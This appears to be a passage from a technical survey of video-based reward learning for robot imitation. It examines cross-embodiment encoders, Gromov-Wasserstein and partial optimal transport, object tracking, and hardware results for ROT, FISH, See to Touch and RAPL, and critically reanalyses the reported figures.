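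When the expert has a different body, the problem is worse than in the earlier example, where arm features outweighed object features but the robot could at least match the expert's arm. Researchers have tried training encoders to ignore the body, changing what the matching rule compares, and tracking only the object.

### Embeddings that leave out the body

XIRL (Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning), presented by Zakka and colleagues in 2021, is an early example of the first approach. It trains an encoder by temporal cycle consistency on videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task, which can be at different speeds. The object's distance from the goal helps to identify the stage of the task because it changes in a similar way in all the videos, whereas an agent's shape doesn't help because it stays the same throughout its video.

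XIRL uses no transport plan. Its reward is closeness to the goal in embedding space:

$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - g \rVert$$

where $g$ represents the finished task.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used a reward of this kind as a baseline when testing whether RAPL's encoder still works after a change of body. They trained every reward model on videos of a short stick in the two-dimensional X-Magical world, then used the rewards to train a gripper in the avoiding task and a medium-length stick in the grouping task. Policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the true reward, while policies trained with the progress baseline or direct reward prediction had success rates barely above zero.

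The progress baseline's failure is weak evidence about XIRL, because both tasks include a preference that a progress reward can't capture, and the encoder learned from only one body, whereas XIRL relies on videos of several. The failure of direct prediction is more informative. The method was competitive in this world when the body stayed the same, so it had probably come to depend on how the short stick looked or moved.

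RAPL's success rate on grouping rose from about 60% with the short stick to about 80% with the medium one. (The conference paper reports a relative improvement of 33%, and the 2024 extension reports the same change as 20 percentage points, written as 20%.) Tian and colleagues explain that a longer stick keeps two objects together more easily. The rise therefore shows that a reward learned from a less capable body didn't prevent a more capable one from doing better, but not that changing the body improved the reward.

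Their second test is closer to real robotics. They trained RAPL on videos of a simulated Franka arm and used it to reward a simulated Kuka arm, again for pushing two objects together. The table gives each reward's average rank correlation with the true reward over 100 Kuka videos, and the difference from its correlation for the Franka.

| Reward | Correlation with the Kuka | Change from the Franka |
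|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet with transport | 0.12 | +0.21 |
| MVP with transport | 0.02 | +0.12 |
| MVP tuned on images of the task, with transport | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| R3M with transport | −0.14 | −0.17 |

RAPL keeps most of its correlation, but its lead over direct prediction is only 0.16. The ImageNet encoder wasn't trained on either arm, and its correlation still changed by 0.21, so differences of this size can arise without any learning about a particular body. Tuning had raised MVP's correlation by 0.29 with the Franka but made no difference with the Kuka. If the tuning images showed the Franka, which seems likely, much of the gain may have been specific to that arm.

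The policies give stronger evidence for RAPL. Its reward trained the Kuka about as well as the true reward did, while the alternatives again stayed near zero. The expert videos seem to have shown the Franka too, since the paper's appendix describes them as preferred videos from the ranking data. If so, the frame costs compared one arm with another, as the plotted transport plans certainly did. With RAPL, the plan between a Franka expert video and a Kuka video that the user would like is sharply diagonal, while the plan for a disliked Kuka video is nearly even. In the 2024 extension, attention maps for Kuka images also show that RAPL relies more on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region than direct prediction does.

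No ranking compared a Franka with a Kuka, so it isn't obvious why this works. One likely reason is that the ranked videos included many where the arm moved differently but the result was about as good. Training pulls the embeddings of such videos together, so they depend less on the arm's pose. The new arm's shape could still shift every embedding, but this does little harm if the shift is about the same in every frame.

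That explanation would make the transfer less certain for a human hand. Two industrial arms, or two sticks of different lengths, move in similar ways and hide similar parts of the scene, whereas a hand can close around an object and hide it completely. Tian and colleagues' physical trials in 2024 don't settle this question, because they used a Franka arm throughout.

### Comparing distances within each video

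The Gromov-Wasserstein distance never compares a frame of one body with a frame of another. Let $d_R(t,t')$ be the distance between rollout frames $t$ and $t'$, and $d_E(j,j')$ the distance between expert frames $j$ and $j'$. The plan $P$ obeys the usual mass rules and minimises

$$\sum_{t,j}\sum_{t',j'} \bigl| d_R(t,t') - d_E(j,j') \bigr| \, P_{tj} \, P_{t'j'}$$

If the plan matches $t$ to $j$ and $t'$ to $j'$, the two rollout frames should be as far apart as the two expert frames. The two sets of embeddings can come from different encoders and have different lengths. Zhu and colleagues recommend this distance when we can trust the distances within each body's data but not the distances between the two bodies' data.

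Suppose the expert's embeddings are single numbers, 0, 1 and 3. The robot has its own encoder, whose numbers are unrelated to the expert's. It maps the robot's starting point to 10 and the goal to 13.

| Rollout | Robot's embeddings | Gromov-Wasserstein cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 10, 11, 13 | 0 |
| Moves the opposite way | 10, 9, 7 | 0 |
| Never moves | 10, 10, 10 | 1.33 |
| Copies the expert, but its encoder uses units half as large | 20, 22, 26 | 1.33 |

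The second row shows an ambiguity in this cost. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a set of points leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so the cost can't distinguish a rollout from its mirror image. A robot that pushes an object away from the goal can get the same total reward as one that pushes it there. If a task has two sides, such as pouring into the left or the right cup, the distances may not show which side the expert chose.

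When frames are evenly spaced, the plan can also match them in the wrong order. If the expert's embeddings were 0, 1 and 2 and the robot copied them perfectly, a plan that matched the robot's first frame to the expert's last would also have zero cost. The total would be right, but the plan wouldn't show which stage the robot had reached.

In the last row of the table, a perfect copy has the same transport cost as never moving because the robot's encoder gives larger numbers. Dividing each encoder's distances by a fixed typical value can correct this. Dividing each rollout's distances by the largest one in that rollout would be a mistake, because a robot that moved by a millimetre in the right proportions would then match the expert.

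Knowing some correspondences between the two bodies would remove much of the ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues mention keypoint-guided optimal transport, a 2022 method that uses such pairs. In the example, knowing that 13 for the robot corresponds to 3 for the expert would be enough. The robot that went the wrong way ends 6 away from 13, while the expert ends at 3. A pair of starting frames wouldn't help, since both rollouts move away from the start by the same amounts.

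The distance also takes a lot of computation. It compares pairs of frames in one video with pairs in the other, so two videos of 125 frames require about 244 million comparisons, instead of 15,625 when comparing single frames. Because the plan appears twice in the formula, the problem is no longer a linear program, and a solver can stop at a local optimum. Zhu and colleagues say that adding an entropy term makes approximate solutions practical.

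Fickinger and colleagues introduced the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to imitation learning in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2022). Their method compares how often the expert and learner visit each state and take each action, then turns the resulting transport plan into a reward. Human videos have no action labels, so a video version would have to compare embeddings instead. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 survey names no later method in its discussion of Gromov-Wasserstein imitation. The approach is mathematically possible for rewards computed from video, but remains largely untested.

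### Matching whole clips

Bodies also differ in what they can do. A person may move quickly or use both hands at once, while a robot with one arm has to do one thing after another. The robot's video may then show different situations from the expert's, even if the encoder perfectly removes both bodies.

*One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to match human and robot clips despite such differences. Its method, RHyME, uses the transport cost to find training data rather than to compute a reward. The policy trained on that data takes a human video as its instruction.

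RHyME starts with long robot recordings, which include actions, and a separate collection of short clips of a person handling the same objects. It cuts each robot video into short segments. For each segment, it finds the human clip with the lowest transport cost, using cosine distance between embeddings, then joins the chosen clips into an imagined human demonstration. Supervised learning then trains the policy to reproduce the robot's actions, sometimes with the robot's own video as the instruction and sometimes with the imagined human one.

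A small example shows why transport suits this job. Suppose frames of moving a kettle have the embedding (1, 0) and frames of switching on a light have (0, 1). A robot clip shows the kettle for half its length and the light for the other half. In one human clip, a person does both at once, and every frame is halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71). The cosine cost between any robot frame and any of these frames is 0.29, so the clip's transport cost is also 0.29. A second human clip shows only the kettle. Its frames have a cosine cost of 0 to half of the robot's frames and 1 to the other half, so its transport cost is 0.5. Transport therefore selects the clip that shows both tasks, even though none of its frames closely matches any of the robot's. A constant difference in appearance that adds the same amount to every human clip's cost would not affect the selection, because only the order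 of the costs matters.

Kedia and colleagues tested RHyME in a simulated kitchen with a Franka arm. They drew the demonstrator as a sphere that follows the gripper's position, and made it behave less and less like the robot across three datasets. In the hardest dataset, where the demonstrator does two tasks at once, RHyME's policy completed 53% of the tasks shown. XSkill, an earlier method that trains on robot videos alone and relies on a shared embedding when it receives a human video, completed 1%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, though these were five saved versions of the policy tested on the same 20 videos.

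Retrieving clips with optimal transport as the distance worked better on all three datasets than using temporal cycle consistency. Cycle consistency matches each robot frame to a human frame, then matches that human frame back to a robot frame, which should be the original one. A human frame that shows both tasks lies between the robot's kettle frames and its light frames in the embedding space, so the match back can land on a frame from the wrong task.

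When a real Franka arm imitated videos of a human hand doing tasks in new combinations, RHyME completed 67% of the tasks and XSkill 33%. The light switch seems to explain nearly all of the gap. XSkill never attempted it, while RHyME attempted it every time and completed it in 9 cases out of 10. If each of the ten test videos showed three tasks, RHyME completed 20 of 30 and XSkill 10. Without the light switch, the scores are 11 and 10 out of 20. Transport thus helped on the task whose embeddings differed most between hand and robot, and made little difference on the others.

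These results support transport more strongly as a measure of similarity between bodies than as a reward. Retrieval only has to rank the right clip first among those available. A reward has to rank many slightly different rollouts of the same task, and training will push the policy toward any behaviour the reward scores too highly. However, RHyME can't learn a skill from a human video unless the robot data contain it, and Kedia and colleagues add that the data must also include the transitions between tasks. A reward has neither restriction, because the robot finds its own actions.

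A reward could allow for the robot's limits by using partial transport, a variant that Zhu and colleagues describe for incomplete or flawed demonstrations. Partial transport moves only a set share of the mass, so expert frames that the robot can't reproduce may stay unmatched. However, the robot can also leave out the hard part of the task. In the original three-frame example, a robot that never moves has a cost of 0.4. If the plan has to move only two thirds of the mass, it leaves the goal frame unmatched, and the cost falls to 0.067.

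### Tracking the object

If the user cares only about what happens to an object, the reward can leave out the body. Kedia and colleagues cite two methods from 2022 that do this. WHIRL masks the person and the robot out of the images. GraphIRL extracts the objects' movement and applies temporal cycle consistency to it.

Masking keeps the rest of the scene, including any irrelevant background. It also hides whatever is behind the mask, which differs between a hand and a gripper. *EmbodiSwap*, the 2025 method that uses V-JEPA to build a policy, instead draws a robot over the person in its training videos.

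HuDOR applies object tracking to robot hands. Guzey and colleagues introduced it in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024). An existing point tracker follows points on the object in a human video and in the robot's attempts, and the reward depends on how well the object's movements agree. A minimal reward of this kind is

$$r_t = -\lVert (x_t - x_0) - (y_t - y_0) \rVert$$

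where $x_t$ is the object's position in the rollout and $y_t$ its position in the expert video. Subtracting the starting positions allows the object to begin in a different place.

In the example at the start of this section, the robot that does the task now gets a reward of 0 in every frame, while the one that hides its arm averages −0.5. Neither body appears in the formula, so the robot gains nothing by hiding its arm. A single position doesn't capture rotation, which matters for a bottle that tips while its centre barely moves. Tracking several points on the object solves this.

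This formula pairs frames by time, so a robot that works more slowly than the expert loses reward. But the tracked positions can also replace the embeddings in matching by optimal transport or by a rule that respects order, such as ORCA. With both objects tracked, the reward in the grouping task would depend on the distance between them, if the matching uses their positions and not just their progress.

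However, this reward gives no guidance until the robot touches the object, because every earlier movement leaves the object where it is and gets the same reward. A robot that starts with random movements may take a very long time to find the object, so the method needs a starting policy that already brings the gripper close. An image-based transport reward can at least encourage the arm to approach, if the encoder maps a hand near the object and a gripper near the object to similar embeddings.

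Someone also has to choose which objects to track. Fingers often cover an object just when its movement matters most, which can make the tracker lose it. Cloth, liquids and food scraps have no fixed set of points to follow, and tasks such as waving involve no object.

The reward also leaves out how the body handles the object. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, the user wants the robot to lift a bag of chips by its edges without squeezing the middle. The bag can follow the same path either way, so a tracker that records only its position and rotation can't distinguish the two grasps. It also wouldn't detect an elbow passing close to an espresso machine. A user could add a penalty for coming near the machine, but that means writing part of the reward by hand, which imitation from video was supposed to avoid.

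## Trials on physical robots

In the trials below, a person demonstrated each task by steering the robot itself, so the expert and the learner had the same body.

| | ROT (2022) | FISH (2023) | *See to Touch* (2023) | RAPL (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | xArm 7 | xArm 7, Allegro hand, Stretch | Allegro hand on a Jaco arm | Franka |
| Camera | one, fixed | one, fixed (on the gripper for the Stretch) | one, in the scene | wrist and third-person |
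| Encoder for the reward | cloned, then updated | cloned, then frozen | trained on images of the task | tuned on 20 human rankings |
| Demonstrations per task | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Practice | 1 hour | up to 20 minutes | up to 30 minutes | none, only recorded rollouts |
| Average success | 90.1% | 93% | 73% | about 67% |

The success rates aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. For RAPL, success means the user approved of how the robot did the task.

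### ROT and its pull towards the cloned policy

Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 14 tasks, including closing a door, hanging up a mug, erasing a board and pouring almonds. They demonstrated each task once with a joystick and trained a policy on it by behaviour cloning. The robot arm then practised for an hour to improve the policy. In 20 tests per task from different starting positions, ROT succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy before practice and 14.6% for RDAC, which replaces the transport reward with an adversarial one.

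The goal was always in the same place, and in at least five tasks the arm was already holding the object when the attempt began. Under these conditions, an arm that returns to the expert's path will usually succeed, so even an encoder that recorded little besides the arm might give good rewards. These trials therefore can't rule out the failure seen in simulation, where an arm copied the expert's movements but left the block behind.

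While the robot practises, ROT keeps pulling the policy towards the demonstration. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr] - \alpha\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert a^e - \pi(s^e)\rVert^2$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future transport reward, and $s^e$ and $a^e$ are the expert's observations and actions. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.03. To set $\lambda$, the program draws a batch of stored observations and counts how often the critic prefers the original cloned policy's action to the current policy's. If it prefers the cloned action for 192 observations out of 256, $\lambda$ is 0.75. The pull fades as the current policy overtakes the cloned one.

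This saves tuning a schedule by hand, and in simulation it worked about as well as a carefully tuned one. But the critic learns from the transport rewards, so if the encoder overrates some wrong behaviour, the critic will overrate it too, and the pull will weaken just when it is needed.

The comparison with RDAC best shows how much the reward itself contributes, because RDAC and ROT start from the same cloned policy and are pulled toward it in the same way. After an hour of practice, RDAC finished 75 percentage points behind ROT and below the cloned policy it started from. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning early in training. The settings they list for the underlying adversarial method also include 2,000 exploration steps, a third of the hour. If RDAC kept that setting, it had less useful practice than ROT. The comparison is good evidence that the transport reward works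 faster, but an hour is too short to show which reward is better in the end.

The 54-point gain over cloning is harder to interpret because the cloned policy had no practice. A useful control would be a robot that starts from the same cloned policy, is pulled towards it in the same way, and practises with a hand-written success signal. Haldar and colleagues ran a similar control in simulation, using the simulator's true reward. It performed strongly, and they describe ROT as coming close to it. Without the demonstrations, a policy trained on the true reward learned more slowly than ROT. Much of ROT's speed therefore seems to come from the demonstrations and not from any advantage of transport over the true reward.

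In further simulated tests, the pull toward the cloned policy helped even when the learning policy started from scratch, but learning quickly also required starting from the cloned policy. Haldar and colleagues didn't repeat these tests on the robot arm, so we don't know how much each component contributed to the 54-point gain there.

ROT did much worse than usual at pressing a switch and at the hardest version of a peg task. Haldar and colleagues suggest this is because the camera can't easily show whether the switch has gone down, or whether the peg is inside the box or behind it. A second camera or a touch sensor might provide information that is missing from the image, which a better encoder can't do.

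### FISH: correcting a movement that is nearly right

FISH never changes its starting policy. This policy either replays the expert's actions or looks up similar frames in the demonstrations and averages their actions. The robot learns a second policy, the residual, whose output is added to the first:

$$a = a_{\text{start}} + a_{\text{residual}}$$

A person also chooses which directions of movement the residual is allowed to adjust. The most restricted version adjusts only the height when flipping a bagel with a spatula.

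| Task | Robot | Demonstrations | Starting policy | ROT | FISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | Stretch | 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | Stretch | 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching off a light | Stretch | 1 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Flipping a cube | Allegro hand | 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Spinning a bottle cap | Allegro hand | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Picking up a dollar bill | Allegro hand | 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
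| Putting a peg in a cup | xArm | 3 | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Flipping a bagel | xArm | 2 | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Inserting a key | xArm | 1 | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Except on the Stretch, each figure comes from ten trials, and the object's position varied between trials. Each Stretch figure comes from five trials, and the robot's starting position varied instead.

ROT averaged 24% in these trials, compared with 90% in its own paper. Here the objects moved, practice was at most a third as long, and the Allegro hand had 16 joints to explore. ROT and FISH use the same transport formula, so FISH's lead must come from its fixed starting policy, frozen encoder and restricted exploration. Haldar and colleagues report that FISH beat the strongest alternatives even without restrictions on exploration. On the Allegro hand, the restrictions also prevented damage from finger collisions, which ROT caused by exploring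 every joint.

Regularization toward the initial policy, which was so important in ROT, hurt performance in FISH. When Haldar and colleagues used it to keep the residual near zero, success fell from 9 to 4 trials in 10 on the bagel task and from 8 to 4 on the dollar bill task, because the corrections became too small to help.

When trained with the transport reward but no starting policy, the robot failed all ten trials on both tasks. Twenty minutes of practice was enough to correct a nearly right movement but not to learn one from scratch.

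### Encoders in FISH

Haldar and colleagues compared encoders on the same two tasks. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Encoder | Bagel | Dollar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned, frozen | 9 | 8 |
| Cloned, still changing during practice | 9 | 0 |
| MVP | 3 | 0 |
| R3M | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 0 | 0 |
| BYOL | 0 | 0 |

Haldar and colleagues conclude that BYOL, a joint-embedding method, doesn't work well with so little data.

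The encoder affects the reward and the residual policy's input, and in the lookup version it also determines which demonstration frames the starting policy copies. Before any practice on the bagel task, the lookup policy succeeded in three of ten trials with the cloned encoder and in none with an ImageNet encoder, so training with the ImageNet reward started from a worse policy. The dollar-bill results have the further problem, explained earlier, that the starting policy may have changed along with the encoder.

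Details of the policy mattered about as much as the encoder. Without the starting policy's action as an input, the residual policy's success fell to six on the bagel and one on the dollar bill, even with the frozen cloned encoder.

In FISH's tests on new objects, the robot had one demonstration with one object and then practised for five minutes with another, so the reward compared images of different objects. The robot coped with considerable variation in breads, bills and cards, but succeeded less often as the objects became less similar to the one demonstrated. It never flipped a flatbread, which is softer than a bagel, or picked up a wallet, which is thicker and more uneven than a bill. These objects behave differently as well as look different, so the tests can't show whether the failures came from a bad reward or from a movement that no longer works. Stiff pieces of bread in several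 colours would have tested the encoder alone.

### See to Touch: visual rewards for a hand that can feel

Guzey and colleagues fitted an Allegro hand with 15 touch sensors and mounted it on an arm. The hand learned six tasks: inserting a peg, flipping a sponge, turning over an eraser, unstacking bowls, picking up pliers and opening a mint tin. The starting policy replayed a single demonstration recorded with a virtual-reality headset, which the robot then corrected through practice. The policy received images and touch readings, but the transport reward used only images.

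| Policy's input | Reward | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| images and touch | images | 44 |
| touch | touch | 23 |
| images and touch | images and touch | 21 |
| images | images | 19 |

Adding touch data to the policy's input more than doubled its successes, but also adding it to the reward cancelled nearly all of the gain. When the reward included touch, the hand could learn to pinch its own fingers together, setting off the sensors without touching the object. This is unusually direct physical evidence that information useful to a policy can be harmful in a reward.

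The image encoder learned from demonstrations of the task. One part of its loss pulls together the embeddings of frames five steps apart, and the other asks a small network $\hat\Delta$ to predict how the robot's joints moved between them:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_{t+5}}}{\sum_i e^{z_t\cdot z_i}} + \lambda\,\lVert (s_{t+5}-s_t) - \hat\Delta(z_t,z_{t+5})\rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the position of the arm and hand, the sum runs over a set of comparison frames, and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Guzey and colleagues compared this encoder with five others on four tasks:

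| Encoder | Pliers | Bowls | Sponge | Peg | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the loss | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 31 |
| BYOL | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 26 |
| Joint movement only | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Time-contrastive part only | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

The paper gives BYOL's average as 6 out of 10, but BYOL's four results average 6.5. The combined loss led BYOL by five trials in 40, which could easily be chance, so it may not be better. Its lead over the bottom three is more convincing.

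This ranking almost reverses the one from FISH, in which behaviour cloning was best by far and BYOL never succeeded. The starting policy may explain part of the difference. In *See to Touch* it replays recorded actions regardless of the encoder, and even the ImageNet encoder succeeded in 18 of 40 trials. The reward also differs, because *See to Touch* compares the end of the rollout with a single goal image. An encoder trained by behaviour cloning needs to separate frames that call for different actions, which may not help much in judging whether the task is finished. In both comparisons, changing the encoder also changed the policy's visual input, so neither isolates the effect on the reward.

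Success was much lower when the reward matched every frame. Guzey and colleagues attribute this to matches between different stages of the task, and show a failed rollout and a successful one that both received a total of −11 under that reward. But in the failed rollout, the hand's pose also resembled the expert's while the object was in a different place. The embedding may have given the hand too much weight, and requiring matches to follow the order of the task wouldn't fix that.

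### RAPL: using the reward to label recordings

In the 2024 extension of their RAPL paper, Tian and colleagues used the transport reward on hardware without any trial and error. They first trained a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise. The training data had 100 demonstrations per task, showing several ways of doing each one. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle before placing it gently in a bowl, but the trained policy often did these things differently.

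The user ranked 20 sets of recorded rollouts for each task, and RAPL trained its encoder on those rankings. The resulting transport reward then ranked 200 more sets automatically. Direct preference optimisation used these synthetic rankings to tune the policy. For a preferred movement $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$ from the same starting image, its standard form maximises the logarithm of

$$\sigma\!\left(\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right]\right)$$

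where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before tuning and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the probability of the preferred movement and halving that of the rejected one raises this value from 0.5 to 0.8.

The user graded the tuned robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share graded as good. The last three methods also use transport rewards to produce the rankings, but with other encoders.

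| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 manual labels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct prediction, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct prediction, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Temporal cycle consistency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

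RAPL and the manual labels both average 0.67. RAPL does much better than direct prediction from the same 20 rankings. Its lead over direct prediction from 60 rankings is smaller, about 0.67 to 0.50, and could be chance with only 45 trials each. R3M's rankings lowered the score for the chips from 0.4 to 0.1, so an unsuitable encoder can teach the policy the wrong preference.

The claimed fivefold saving in feedback is the ratio of 100 manual labels to 20 rankings. Tian and colleagues didn't measure how many manual labels the policy needed to reach the same score. If 50 would have been enough, the saving would be only 2.5-fold. A ranking may also contain more information than a manual label. Each RAPL ranking orders three videos, which gives three pairwise comparisons, so 20 rankings give 60. If each manual label compared one pair, as the tuning step does, the 100 labels contained less than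 twice as much information as the 20 rankings, though ranking three videos is probably quicker than making three separate comparisons. RAPL also tuned the policy on 200 synthetic rankings, twice the number of manual labels.

Even so, these are real human judgments, whereas most of RAPL's evidence relies on simulated ones. They support using RAPL to sort recordings made by an existing policy, but don't show that a physical robot could be trained with RAPL's reward.

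### Moving the camera

Trials that keep the camera where it was for the demonstration miss many of an encoder's weaknesses. A high success rate in such trials doesn't show that the encoder ignores the background.

Guzey and colleagues tested the effect of moving the camera in the bowl task. They kept the old demonstration and encoder and let the robot practise with the new view.

| Camera's new position | Successes out of 10 |
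|---|---|
| Not moved | 9 |
| 2 cm away | 6 |
| 2 to 10 cm away | 2 |
| More than 12 cm away, and turned | 1 |

The method worked nine times out of ten, but moving a camera by the width of a hand made its success rate collapse. The paper attributes this to the encoder, which hadn't learned to give the same scene similar embeddings from different views, so the reward no longer reflected success. The policy's visual input also came from that encoder, which may account for some of the drop.

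On the Stretch robot, FISH succeeded in all 15 trials, even though the camera was on the gripper and its view changed constantly. The robot started each trial from a random position in front of the door, drawer or switch. It was the only robot in these trials whose reward camera moved with it by design, and the result shows that a transport reward doesn't need a still background.

Because the camera view moves with the gripper, lining up the gripper with the handle as in the demonstration also lines up the rest of the image, including the cupboard and the wall behind it. The background then indicates the gripper's position, so an encoder that keeps it may give a better reward. The result might be different if someone repainted the cupboard after the demonstration. With only five trials per task, a robot could get a perfect score and still fail fairly often in longer use.

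### Hardware trials of 2025 and 2026

Newer hardware trials address changes in scene or body, but mostly with other methods. *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025) trains a cloned policy on 32 demonstrations per task, altering irrelevant parts of the images so that the policy depends less on them, and then refines the policy's movements with reinforcement learning. The same alterations could help an encoder used to compute a reward, but making the policy robust doesn't by itself make the reward robust.

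*ImMimic* (2025) matches human videos with robot recordings to create training data rather than rewards. It reports that matching by visual features may work less well when a scene contains clutter or distracting objects, while matching by actions remains reliable. Matching by actions isn't possible when a reward is computed from video alone.

*GenFlowRL* (2025) comes closer to learning a reward from a body other than the robot's. It tracks how objects move in five human-hand demonstrations per task, for picking and placing, pouring, pivoting and folding. On a physical xArm 7, its reward rose steadily while the arm carried out planned movements that matched the expert's. The arm didn't learn from the reward in this test, so the result doesn't show whether training would reveal behaviour that the reward scores incorrectly.

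The most recent trial, in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), uses a competing kind of reward, in which a model trained on images and text checks whether the robot has put a lid on a pot. With a prompt improved using demonstrations, this reward trained a physical robot about as well as a hand-written success test did. After about 100 attempts, success was 20% higher than with the original prompt, under which the model often classified failures as successes. The physical comparison doesn't include a transport reward, so it doesn't show which kind works better when the scene changes.

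FISH's bagel task would be a good test of that. Researchers could change the tablecloth and lighting, then have the robot practise with the original demonstrations. If they gave the policy its own encoder, trained on the new scene, they could attribute any drop in success to the reward.
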